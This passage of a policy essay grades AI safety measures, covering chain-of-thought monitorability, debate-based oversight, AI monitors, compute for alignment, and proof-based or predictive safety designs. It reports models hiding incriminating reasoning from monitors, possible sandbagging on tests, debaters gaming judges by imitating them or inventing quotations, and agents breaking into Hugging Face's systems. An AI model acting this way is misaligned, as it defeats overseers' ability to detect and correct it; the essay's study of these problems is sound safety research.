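Companies have also broken such rules by accident. OpenAI admitted that it had graded some models' chains of thought during training, and concluded after an investigation that this was unlikely to have made the models much harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it too had accidentally put training pressure on its models' reasoning. Outsiders learned of these problems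 because the companies told them, as was also the case with Anthropic's lapse over its biological-weapons filters.

In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. A model that cannot control what its reasoning shows cannot easily hide anything there. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra controlled its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it was better aligned than Sol. It also added monitoring wherever outside customers' copies of the model use tools, which it said takes a significant amount of computing power.

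In the card, OpenAI also promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment holds up in unfamiliar situations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* points out that the company did not say how it might define the limit. Without a defined limit, nobody can show that OpenAI has broken the promise, so for now it adds little to the company's good intentions.

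### When readability fades by itself

OpenAI's staff believe that Astra became harder to monitor mainly because it is more intelligent, not because of recurrent depth or direct grading of its reasoning. Later research supports part of this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, improves a model's ability to reason without words, as do some design changes. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

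The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, came to a similar view in December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

*Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that greater intelligence explains the whole decline, because the drop was larger than earlier trends suggested. It adds that everyone should hope OpenAI is wrong. A company can reverse a training mistake or a design choice, but it can hardly stop making better models while its competitors continue.

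If OpenAI is right, a company could fully keep its promise not to grade reasoning and still lose most of the protection, which would make its adoption nominal. To protect people, the promise would have to set a minimum level of readability and require the developer to repair or hold back any new model that fell below it. That promise would cost much more to keep, and the cost would rise with each generation of models.

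Lower readability also makes other safety evidence harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often. Such a large drop in detection is unlikely when a monitor can also see a model's actions, as OpenAI's production monitors can. It is more plausible when a model deliberately does badly on a test, because its actions may look like ordinary failure.

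Developers may be able to restore some lost readability through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that made models' reasoning more informative, whether or not its readability had declined. It is unclear how well the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts at evasion. The simplest rule, a strict ban on training the reasoning, might forbid this method. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that firm commitments to protect reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety methods.

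Some researchers think the effort is misdirected. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called readable reasoning too fragile to be a long-term backstop and argued against coordinating the whole field around it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it before a replacement exists. Shavit is right that companies should keep reasoning readable for now. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. But the fragility Achiam described matters for legislation, because a law can take longer to carry out than readable reasoning may last. American railways took 12 years to carry out the law on automatic braking, while *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that this kind of monitoring will last about one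 year if the decline continues. It would therefore be better for a law to require that someone can monitor a model, by any method that works, than to require readable text.

### What outsiders can check

Tools for measuring readability already exist. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets OpenAI uses for this purpose. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a cheaper method, in which any capable language model follows a standard prompt to judge whether reasoning is legible and covers what a reader needs to know.

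But such a test needs the raw text, which customers often cannot get. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in May 2026 that OpenAI showed customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. Companies have good reason to withhold the text, since showing it to users would increase the pressure to tidy it. But withholding it also keeps outsiders from seeing whether it is still informative.

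An inspector may not be able to rely on cruder measures, such as the length of the written reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared models that ran their layers four and eight times, and found no significant correlation between changes in the length of the reasoning and changes in how well a monitor could use it.

Official testers have better access than customers, but not always enough. AISI could not finish testing how easily a monitor could oversee Astra working as an agent, and it had limited time for the tests it did run. Even a complete test would cover only the finished model, so an evaluator would need to inspect the training to find out whether the developer had graded the reasoning.

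*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on, one of which is that the monitor catches harm. The conditions form a chain, so the earliest one to fail shows where monitoring broke down. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover asks every frontier developer to publish how its models' ability to reason without words grows as pretraining improves, as OpenAI has done. Rivals and regulators could compare such figures, but they would still have to trust the companies that produced them.

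The reaction to the Astra report showed why that trust matters. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". In an assurance game, a false rumour that one company has given up can persuade the others to give up too. Pachocki's figure calmed many people, but they had no way to verify it. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, hoped that frontier developers would jointly commit never to train a frontier model whose reasoning nobody could monitor. Pachocki wants legally required safety standards, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

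### The four answers and the grade

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | Each developer of reasoning models. |
| What do they gain or lose? | A developer keeps a tool that it uses to find cheating and investigate incidents. It gives up the chance to tidy the text and may give up stronger designs, which costs more as rivals adopt them. |
| How many must act together? | One can act alone today. If reasoning without words proves much stronger, all frontier developers must. |
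| Who can check and enforce? | Evaluators can test a finished model if the developer gives them access and time. Nobody outside routinely sees how the developer trained it, and no rule sets a minimum level of readability. |

The grade is B because the evidence does not yet show that developers need a common rule to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI has tried to keep its rule since o1-preview though no law requires it to, partly because it needs the text for its own use, and it says it has kept the depth of Astra's computation close to GPT-4's. But nothing outside the company stopped it from releasing a model that was harder to monitor, and nothing outside it requires it to hold back the next one. The grade would fall to C if a competitor gained a large lead with a model that reasons mostly in numbers, because few developers would then keep their models reasoning in words unless a rule required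 all of them to.

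## Using AI systems to supervise and align stronger ones

Training on human feedback depends on people telling good answers from bad ones, which gets harder as models write longer proofs and larger programs. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems that can do more than their supervisors, and most proposals have other AI systems help the supervisor. Some developers also plan to have AI do much of the research on aligning its successors. A company can adopt a better supervision tool without other companies doing the same, and may profit from it, but using AI systems for alignment research takes them away from work on the company's next product.

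### How debate works

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question, and each is rewarded for convincing a judge, who is a person or a weaker model. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than truths. Suppose a model presents a 1,000-step calculation with a mistake in step 612. The judge has no time to check every step, but the opposing model can point to step 612, so the judge needs to check only that one.

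The 2018 proposal included a proof that if both debaters argue perfectly, a judge who can check only short arguments can correctly settle any problem in the class PSPACE, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the result. This class includes working out which side can force a win in many board games, which have too many lines of play to examine one by one.

The proof does not show that training will produce such debaters, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should centre on learning. A dishonest debater can also use an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither side knows how to find. An honest opponent may then be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to identify the faulty step. In prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, one model breaks its argument into smaller claims and a second model estimates the probability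 that each is true, so the second model doesn't have to locate the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts this as progress, but the protocol's guarantees hold only under certain conditions.

### What happens when people and models judge debates

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories that were typically about 7,000 tokens long. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued over three rounds, one for the right answer and one for a wrong one. The judge saw only the debate, in which software marked the quotations that came from the story. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions.

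| What the judge had | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

The best AI judge scored about 92% when it could read the story itself. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while a more persuasive adviser made them less accurate, as we would expect if truth is easier to argue for. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) similarly found that, on subjective questions, models argued more convincingly for positions that matched the views they had given beforehand.

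However, these judges lacked only the story and could trust the quotations, whereas a person overseeing a superhuman system would also lack skill. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat the single adviser on all of them. But it clearly beat a weak judge answering alone only when the judge could not see the text in question. On the other tasks, the advantage was small or absent. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the adviser is probably easy to beat, because it argues for the wrong answer half the time.

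Later work suggests a reason for the mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People may also gain more from debates than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, while a single adviser did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance.

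Carro and colleagues also tested juries, which theorists had suggested as a defence against debaters who exploit one judge's biases. A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of AI judges did not improve accuracy significantly, even with more members. This is a problem for developers, because only AI judges are cheap enough to score the millions of answers that training can require.

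### Training a model through debate

All these experiments tested debate on finished models, but its inventors wanted to train models with it. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did so with mathematics problems:

1. A model writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of critic, writes an objection of limited length.
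3. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether the solution's answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is its share of the votes, and the critic's reward is the rest. Six votes for the solver give it 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers instead reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

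The critic also learned to cheat: in early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing very long objections, because the judge favoured length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, which the judge often accepted. Kenton and colleagues think training through debate will produce models that fool the judge unless developers restrict the players. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

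### Why debate has not reached production

Kenton and colleagues call their results an early step and do not report using debate to train a released model. No other frontier developer appears to have announced doing this, although a company could do it without saying so.

The obstacle to adopting debate looks technical. Debate training has shown a benefit in mathematics, but developers there can often get better results by checking answers directly. Open-ended research and summarising long documents often have no answer to check against, and the DeepMind experiment did not cover such work. Debate also needs more training steps, and about half of each batch trains the critic instead of the solver.

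If debate worked on open-ended tasks, companies would probably adopt it as they adopted feedback training, because they would have a commercial reason to pay these costs. A model that has learned to impress a weak judge is a worse product, and a developer can fix it without cooperation from rivals.

AI companies already use simpler kinds of AI supervision. At Anthropic, one system checks what AI agents are about to do and can stop them. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions in August 2026, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (IT Home, 2026). Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. About 50 of these reach a person, so Anthropic's staff rely on AI for the rest. At OpenAI, new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required (Constantin, 2026). That is a substantial increase, but agents that work on a company's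 own code and servers can do the company a lot of damage.

### The plan to let AI solve alignment

Better supervision is also part of a larger plan, often called bootstrapping. A company builds roughly human-level AI researchers, keeps them under control and has them work on aligning the next generation. It repeats this with each generation and stops if the next one looks too dangerous.

OpenAI published a version of the plan in 2022. In a post that their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed with using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but praised OpenAI for stating a plan at all. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) infers a similar plan from Anthropic's conduct, in which the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and will then pause and use its lead to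 do alignment research.

The plan could fail because people cannot tell whether the AI's alignment research is sound, or because the company never carries it out. An AI system that can do alignment research can also make the next model more capable, and the second use earns money. Companies already assign most of their human researchers to capabilities. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Anyone who expects companies to divide AI labour differently needs to explain why they would.

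One explanation is fear, since a human-level system is closer to being dangerous than today's products. Some defenders of the plan reply that the share of labour spent on safety needn't change. If AI makes every researcher ten times as productive, a safety team with 5% of the labour also gets ten times as much done. Capability research might even speed up less, if it depends more on large training runs that extra researchers cannot shorten. But nobody can yet test this. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

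A company that shifts effort from capabilities to safety will lose ground to its rivals. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to give up. Suppose a developer that is a month ahead raises safety's share of its research computing from 6% to 25%, which leaves 75% for capabilities instead of 94%. If progress is proportional to computing power, it will advance at about 80% of its former pace, and a rival that changes nothing will catch up in about five months. An agreement that slowed every developer would remove this problem.

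### Why waiting is hard for an organisation

Even a company with a comfortable lead might fail to use it. Raymond Arnold (2023), in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, asks what a company would need to be like to follow the plan, leaving aside whether the plan can work technically. Before each increase in capability, someone with authority must ask whether the next system is safe to run, and an indefinite pause must be a real possibility.

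Arnold expects ordinary management problems to get in the way. Staff who do not believe in the danger will work around slow procedures, especially if earlier employers made them follow pointless ones. The signs that it is time to stop will be subtle, and noticing them means giving up major plans. During a pause, managers must find other work for people whose job is to make models more capable. Those people may fear for their jobs and press for a restart, or take what they know to a less careful company.

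Arnold compares AI companies with several other fields:

- Nuclear power stations, airports and nuclear aircraft carriers do dangerous, complicated work with very few failures. Arnold found few other examples.
- A group of five hospitals in Iowa reported a large fall in serious safety incidents, but it took about eight years. Arnold is not sure whether to believe the figures.
- In laboratories that study dangerous germs, according to a former worker, staff put in as little safety effort as they can, and managers argue for the lowest safety category they can justify.

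The laboratories are probably the closest match, because caution slows research there too. The hospitals had an easier task than an AI company would, because they can see when a patient is harmed, while a flaw in alignment research may not show until a much stronger system relies on it. American nuclear plants also answer to inspectors backed by a federal regulator, so their record does not show that a company could become as reliable by changing its culture alone.

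Arnold concludes that building a reliable organisation must be among a company's top three priorities, and admits that this conclusion rests mostly on personal experience of trying to change cultures. The first person to reply welcomed the comparisons and asked for more research on how to organise such a project, because the US government might one day run one or place resident inspectors in the companies.

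In a 2025 follow-up, *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, Arnold asked whether Anthropic's culture was ready for pauses of ten years or more. One person who replied shared the concern that Anthropic did not seem to prioritize planning, but did not think this was so bad, because detailed thinking about the future is not a very good guide to research. That is a fair point about choosing experiments, but it does not help much with stopping, because a company without a plan will probably carry on.

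### How much computing power goes to safety

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to build an AI system that could do alignment research at about human level. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

Anthropic has since published its own estimate that safety work used about 6% of the computing power it spent on AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The figure covers only one week at one company. IT之家 also reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the figure may understate the effort.

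AI is taking over more of the research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. Claude itself did the classifying, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but a company automating its research this quickly may not have the eight years that the Iowa hospitals took.

Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. This suggests that competition limits how much it reserves for safety. In *With $7 trillion on the line* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say that the AI race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

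Outsiders have little other evidence. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counted published papers, but a commenter objected that companies rarely publish the work that improves their best models.

Some writers want AI companies to commit a minimum share of their compute to safety. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes 25% once models score 205 on the ECI, an index of capabilities on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure is based partly on nuclear plants, which often spend 20–30% of their capital costs on safety. But nuclear plants spend that much under a regulator that can refuse them a licence.

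Developers could take computing power for safety research from customers instead of from capability research, though customers would then get less service. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can take it from either. In this model, if developing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving customers' computing power to safety research early on cuts the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Also cutting capability research lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point under the rules Gan tested.

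These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces benefits, which nobody knows. But they offer a company a way to fund safety without falling behind technically. The company would lose revenue instead, and customers who get slower service can switch to a rival.

### Who could check the split

Much work, such as feedback training, serves both safety and capabilities, so a company could meet a quota for safety research by relabelling what it already does. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that holds up when companies try to get round it, so they would count borderline work as capabilities work. They add that the rule would be easier to apply if it counted even narrow safety research as capabilities work. Such a definition might suit a limit on capabilities research, but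 it would not show how much safety research a company does.

Someone must also measure compute use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the chip-hours used by every job. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of this system would be too easy to cheat, but that further measures could limit the measurement error to about 6%. An error of that size could still hide the loss of a safety effort as large as Anthropic's.

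Trade secrets make public checking even harder. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gained unusual access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check them against that evidence.

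### Paying for safety through the tax code

A government could make safety research cheaper for companies instead of ordering them to do it. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe, because they keep the rewards of powerful systems while the public bears the worst risks. American politicians are reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind China. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel therefore propose a tax credit for safety research and incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. They would also take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public AI safety work.

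A tax credit reduces c, the direct cost in the adoption condition. In the earlier example of four companies, a measure cost 3 and brought each adopter 2 in private benefit and reduced risk. A credit for half the cost would reduce c to 1.5, so each company would gain by adopting if its rivals did too. But a company that adopted alone would still lose 6 in business. Even a credit for the entire cost would not make adopting alone worthwhile, because it would cover the company's research spending but not the lost business.

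A credit is therefore better at expanding safety work that companies already want to do than at making them reserve computing power during a race. It has political advantages, since it does not make capability research less profitable and a legislature can pass it without waiting for other countries. Tax offices have long audited claims for research credits, but they would still have to separate safety work from capabilities work, and companies would have a financial incentive to label capabilities work as safety work.

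### The four answers and the grades

| Question | AI supervision tools | Computing power reserved for alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Each developer. | Each developer, or a government that sets a minimum share. |
| What do they gain or lose? | A developer gets models that are less likely to game their training and agents that do less damage. It pays for extra computing. | A developer gives up some of its lead or some of its revenue. If the research succeeds, rivals and the public share the benefit. |
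| How many must act together? | One. | One can reserve a small share. For a share large enough to slow a company down, all frontier developers must. |
| Who can check and enforce? | The developer, which would notice if its models got worse. | Nobody yet. Companies produce the figures themselves, and no agreed definition separates safety from capabilities. |

Supervision tools get an A for adoptability because developers already run AI monitors on their agents and would have their own reasons to train with debate if it worked on tasks without checkable answers.

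Reserving effort for alignment gets a D. Anthropic devotes 6% to it without any rule, but bootstrapping would require a company to devote far more when its lead is most valuable, and a rival that refused could overtake it within months. A legislature could already require a minimum share, but no inspector could yet tell whether a company had met it or had only relabeled capability research as alignment. With an agreed definition and reliable records of computing use, the grade would rise to C.

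## Building AI with proofs of safety, or without goals

Feedback training, filters and monitors are meant to make general-purpose agents behave. Some researchers would rather build a different kind of system. Guaranteed safe AI would come with a mathematical argument that it will stay within set limits, and Scientist AI would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. Either might be much safer than an ordinary agent, but a company that switched would have to give up or restrict a product that customers already buy.

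### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) starts from the point that testing can find failures but cannot show that none are left. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. Bridge builders once had a similar problem. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

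A guaranteed safe system needs three things besides the AI itself:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It must cover every effect that matters for safety and, where possible, err on the side of caution.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, such as a maximum probability of a serious accident.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

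Suppose a neural network controls a battery that keeps a small power grid close to 50 hertz. In the world model, changes in supply and demand shift the frequency by at most 0.1 hertz each second. The specification requires the frequency to stay within 0.2 hertz of 50. The verifier has to show that, from anywhere in that range, the network's correction brings the frequency to within 0.1 hertz of 50. The next shift then leaves it at most 0.2 hertz from 50, so the grid is still within its limits a second later and, by the same reasoning, every second after that.

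The verifier can divide the range of possible frequencies into short intervals and calculate the largest and smallest correction the network could give anywhere in each one. If every interval passes, the proof covers all the frequencies, whereas a test could try only some of them.

Now suppose a power station fails and shifts the frequency by 0.3 hertz in one second. The grid could end up 0.4 hertz from its target, twice the permitted distance. The proof contains no mistake, but it relied on a world model that was wrong. Partly for this reason, in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes systems that combine a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller. Here, the monitor could detect a shift larger than the model allows and switch control to the backup.

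### A British programme changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, has put £59 million into this approach. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024, with David Dalrymple as director, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA wanted to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" whose safety others could verify.

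Ordinary AI improved faster than ARIA had expected. The agency had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work, but dropped the idea in November 2025 because it thought frontier models would acquire many of the same skills. Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency would probably have picked none of the applicants. ARIA moved £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

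ARIA then cancelled a funding round for AI that controls physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to the web page for its *Safeguarded AI* programme. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA says the programme had relied on the possibility that developers would not make dangerous general-purpose AI openly available, and that events had disproved this. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA had good reason to keep hoping for such an agreement, so its change of mind is strong evidence that developers will not accept a gatekeeper voluntarily.

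Software is also easier to prove things about than a power grid. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of its programming language, so engineers already have most of the world model. An American defence project showed about a decade ago that this can work outside the laboratory. Its verified software, which included the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter built to carry a crew. But the work of writing such proofs used to grow steeply with the size of the program.

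### What cheap proofs change

AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). A month later the company Axiom Math, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to the announcement, dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff did the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

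These results make it much harder to object that formal proof costs too much. But Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, mathematicians agree on what it means, and nobody has to model the outside world to prove it. In the grid example, the proof takes a few sentences, and the assumption about the 0.1 hertz is the part most likely to be wrong. Ammann expects that as proofs scale up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully.

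Specifications are even harder to write for a general assistant. Engineers can agree on frequency limits for a power grid, but an assistant may answer medical questions, write software and email strangers, so its world model would have to include how people react. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once or having a system learn them. Better predictions alone would not prevent unsafe decisions, which can also come from errors in what a system observes, remembers or carries out, according to *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works.

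*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that agents could learn world models that a computer can analyse formally. It cites research in which the error of a simplified model could be measured. If proofs were easy to produce, engineers could change an assumption and run the proof again. In the grid example, they could raise the largest assumed shift from 0.1 to 0.3 hertz and see that no correction could keep the frequency within 0.2. But the proof can account for the power station failing only if someone has thought of that possibility. Easier proofs would therefore make this approach much more practical for software and machinery, but would help much less with general assistants.

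### An AI that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. He and his colleagues worry that training an AI to imitate people and win their approval can give it goals that nobody intended, such as preserving itself. Their alternative centres on a Predictor, which reads a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor returns 5% for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

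The Predictor's training data separates facts from claims. A temperature reading is entered as a fact, while a forum post about the climate is entered only as a record that a certain person wrote it. The Predictor has to estimate whether the post's claim is true as part of explaining why the person made it. This is meant to let the Predictor learn from human writing without imitating the writers.

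The Predictor's training must also be "consequence-invariant", which means that it never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause. LawZero gives the example of a World Cup footballer who wants to predict the result correctly, and who can do so by forecasting defeat and then playing badly. The Predictor could not raise its score this way, because the score depends only on how well it explains a fixed set of data.

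According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero wants to use the Predictor first as a guardrail on agents such as Claude and Gemini. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and ordinary software compares them with fixed limits before letting the agent proceed.

The Predictor can also check its own answers. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) measure how much an answer raises the odds of harm compared with giving none. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 30% chance of harm if it answers and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the system withholds the answer.

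### What LawZero has shown so far

LawZero's main result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous ones, before training, in any group of Predictors that fit the data equally well. C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

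Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, and that C is small because training never rewards the consequences of an answer. The rarity of dangerous Predictors alone is not very reassuring, because networks that can translate French are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them easily. The argument depends on training not indirectly favouring a dangerous Predictor over a safe one that fits the data just as well. This assumption is plausible but needs to be tested, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed some experiments.

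The result does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor. The paper also sets out requirements for separating facts from claims but does not provide a finished method. That is a serious gap, because the method would have to work on all of the training data.

Other predictive guardrails have had practical problems. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent that consulted a guardrail called SafePred while handling an appeal to restore a video. SafePred returned a risk score of zero and an instruction to work out a safer next step. The agent treated the score as approval and went ahead with its original plan. LawZero's guardrail would block actions instead of giving advice, so an agent could not misread it this way. But if the Predictor wrongly estimated a low risk, the action would still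 go through.

LawZero had raised US$30 million by its launch and more than US$35 million by August 2025, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026. That September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million, or about US$216 million (LawZero, 2026). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Its research page includes tests of existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, but the organisation does not appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI.

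### Who would give up a saleable agent?

Customers pay for agents because agents complete tasks. A Predictor can estimate the probability that a program contains a bug, but it doesn't fix the bug. Even if LawZero is right that its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, the system would lack performance competitiveness because it would not do much of the work people want from AI. The design also doesn't fit existing training methods, since a ban on rewarding consequences would rule out training on human feedback. A company that replaced its agents with a Predictor would lose most of its customers to rivals, so d in the adoption condition would be very large.

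Using Scientist AI as a guardrail avoids most of this loss, because a developer could keep its agent. The guardrail would burden developers in much the way misuse filters do. However, the Predictor would have to foresee the possible consequences of the most capable models' actions, even as those models' written reasoning becomes less informative. LawZero may struggle to keep up with frontier developers on its budget. Public money means LawZero does not have to sell agents, but it does not oblige OpenAI or Google to install the guardrail.

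Developers have a better reason to adopt proof tools. Dalrymple expects them to use ARIA's tools in training, because a model can cheat a set of tests more easily than a checker that requires a proof for every case. Training with them would make models better at writing correct software, which customers will pay for, so companies will probably adopt the verifier for their own benefit. They have much less reason to adopt the world model and specification, since these would restrict a general assistant.

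The incentives are different for critical infrastructure. A company that runs a region's power lines usually has no direct rival there, so it would not lose customers by choosing a narrower controller. It wants one job done reliably, and may be unwilling to let AI do that job without a proof. Ammann looks for applications whose benefits could reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and gives grid balancing as an example. Industry has also shown some interest. HASH, a start-up that ARIA funds, has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and is building tools with industrial partners.

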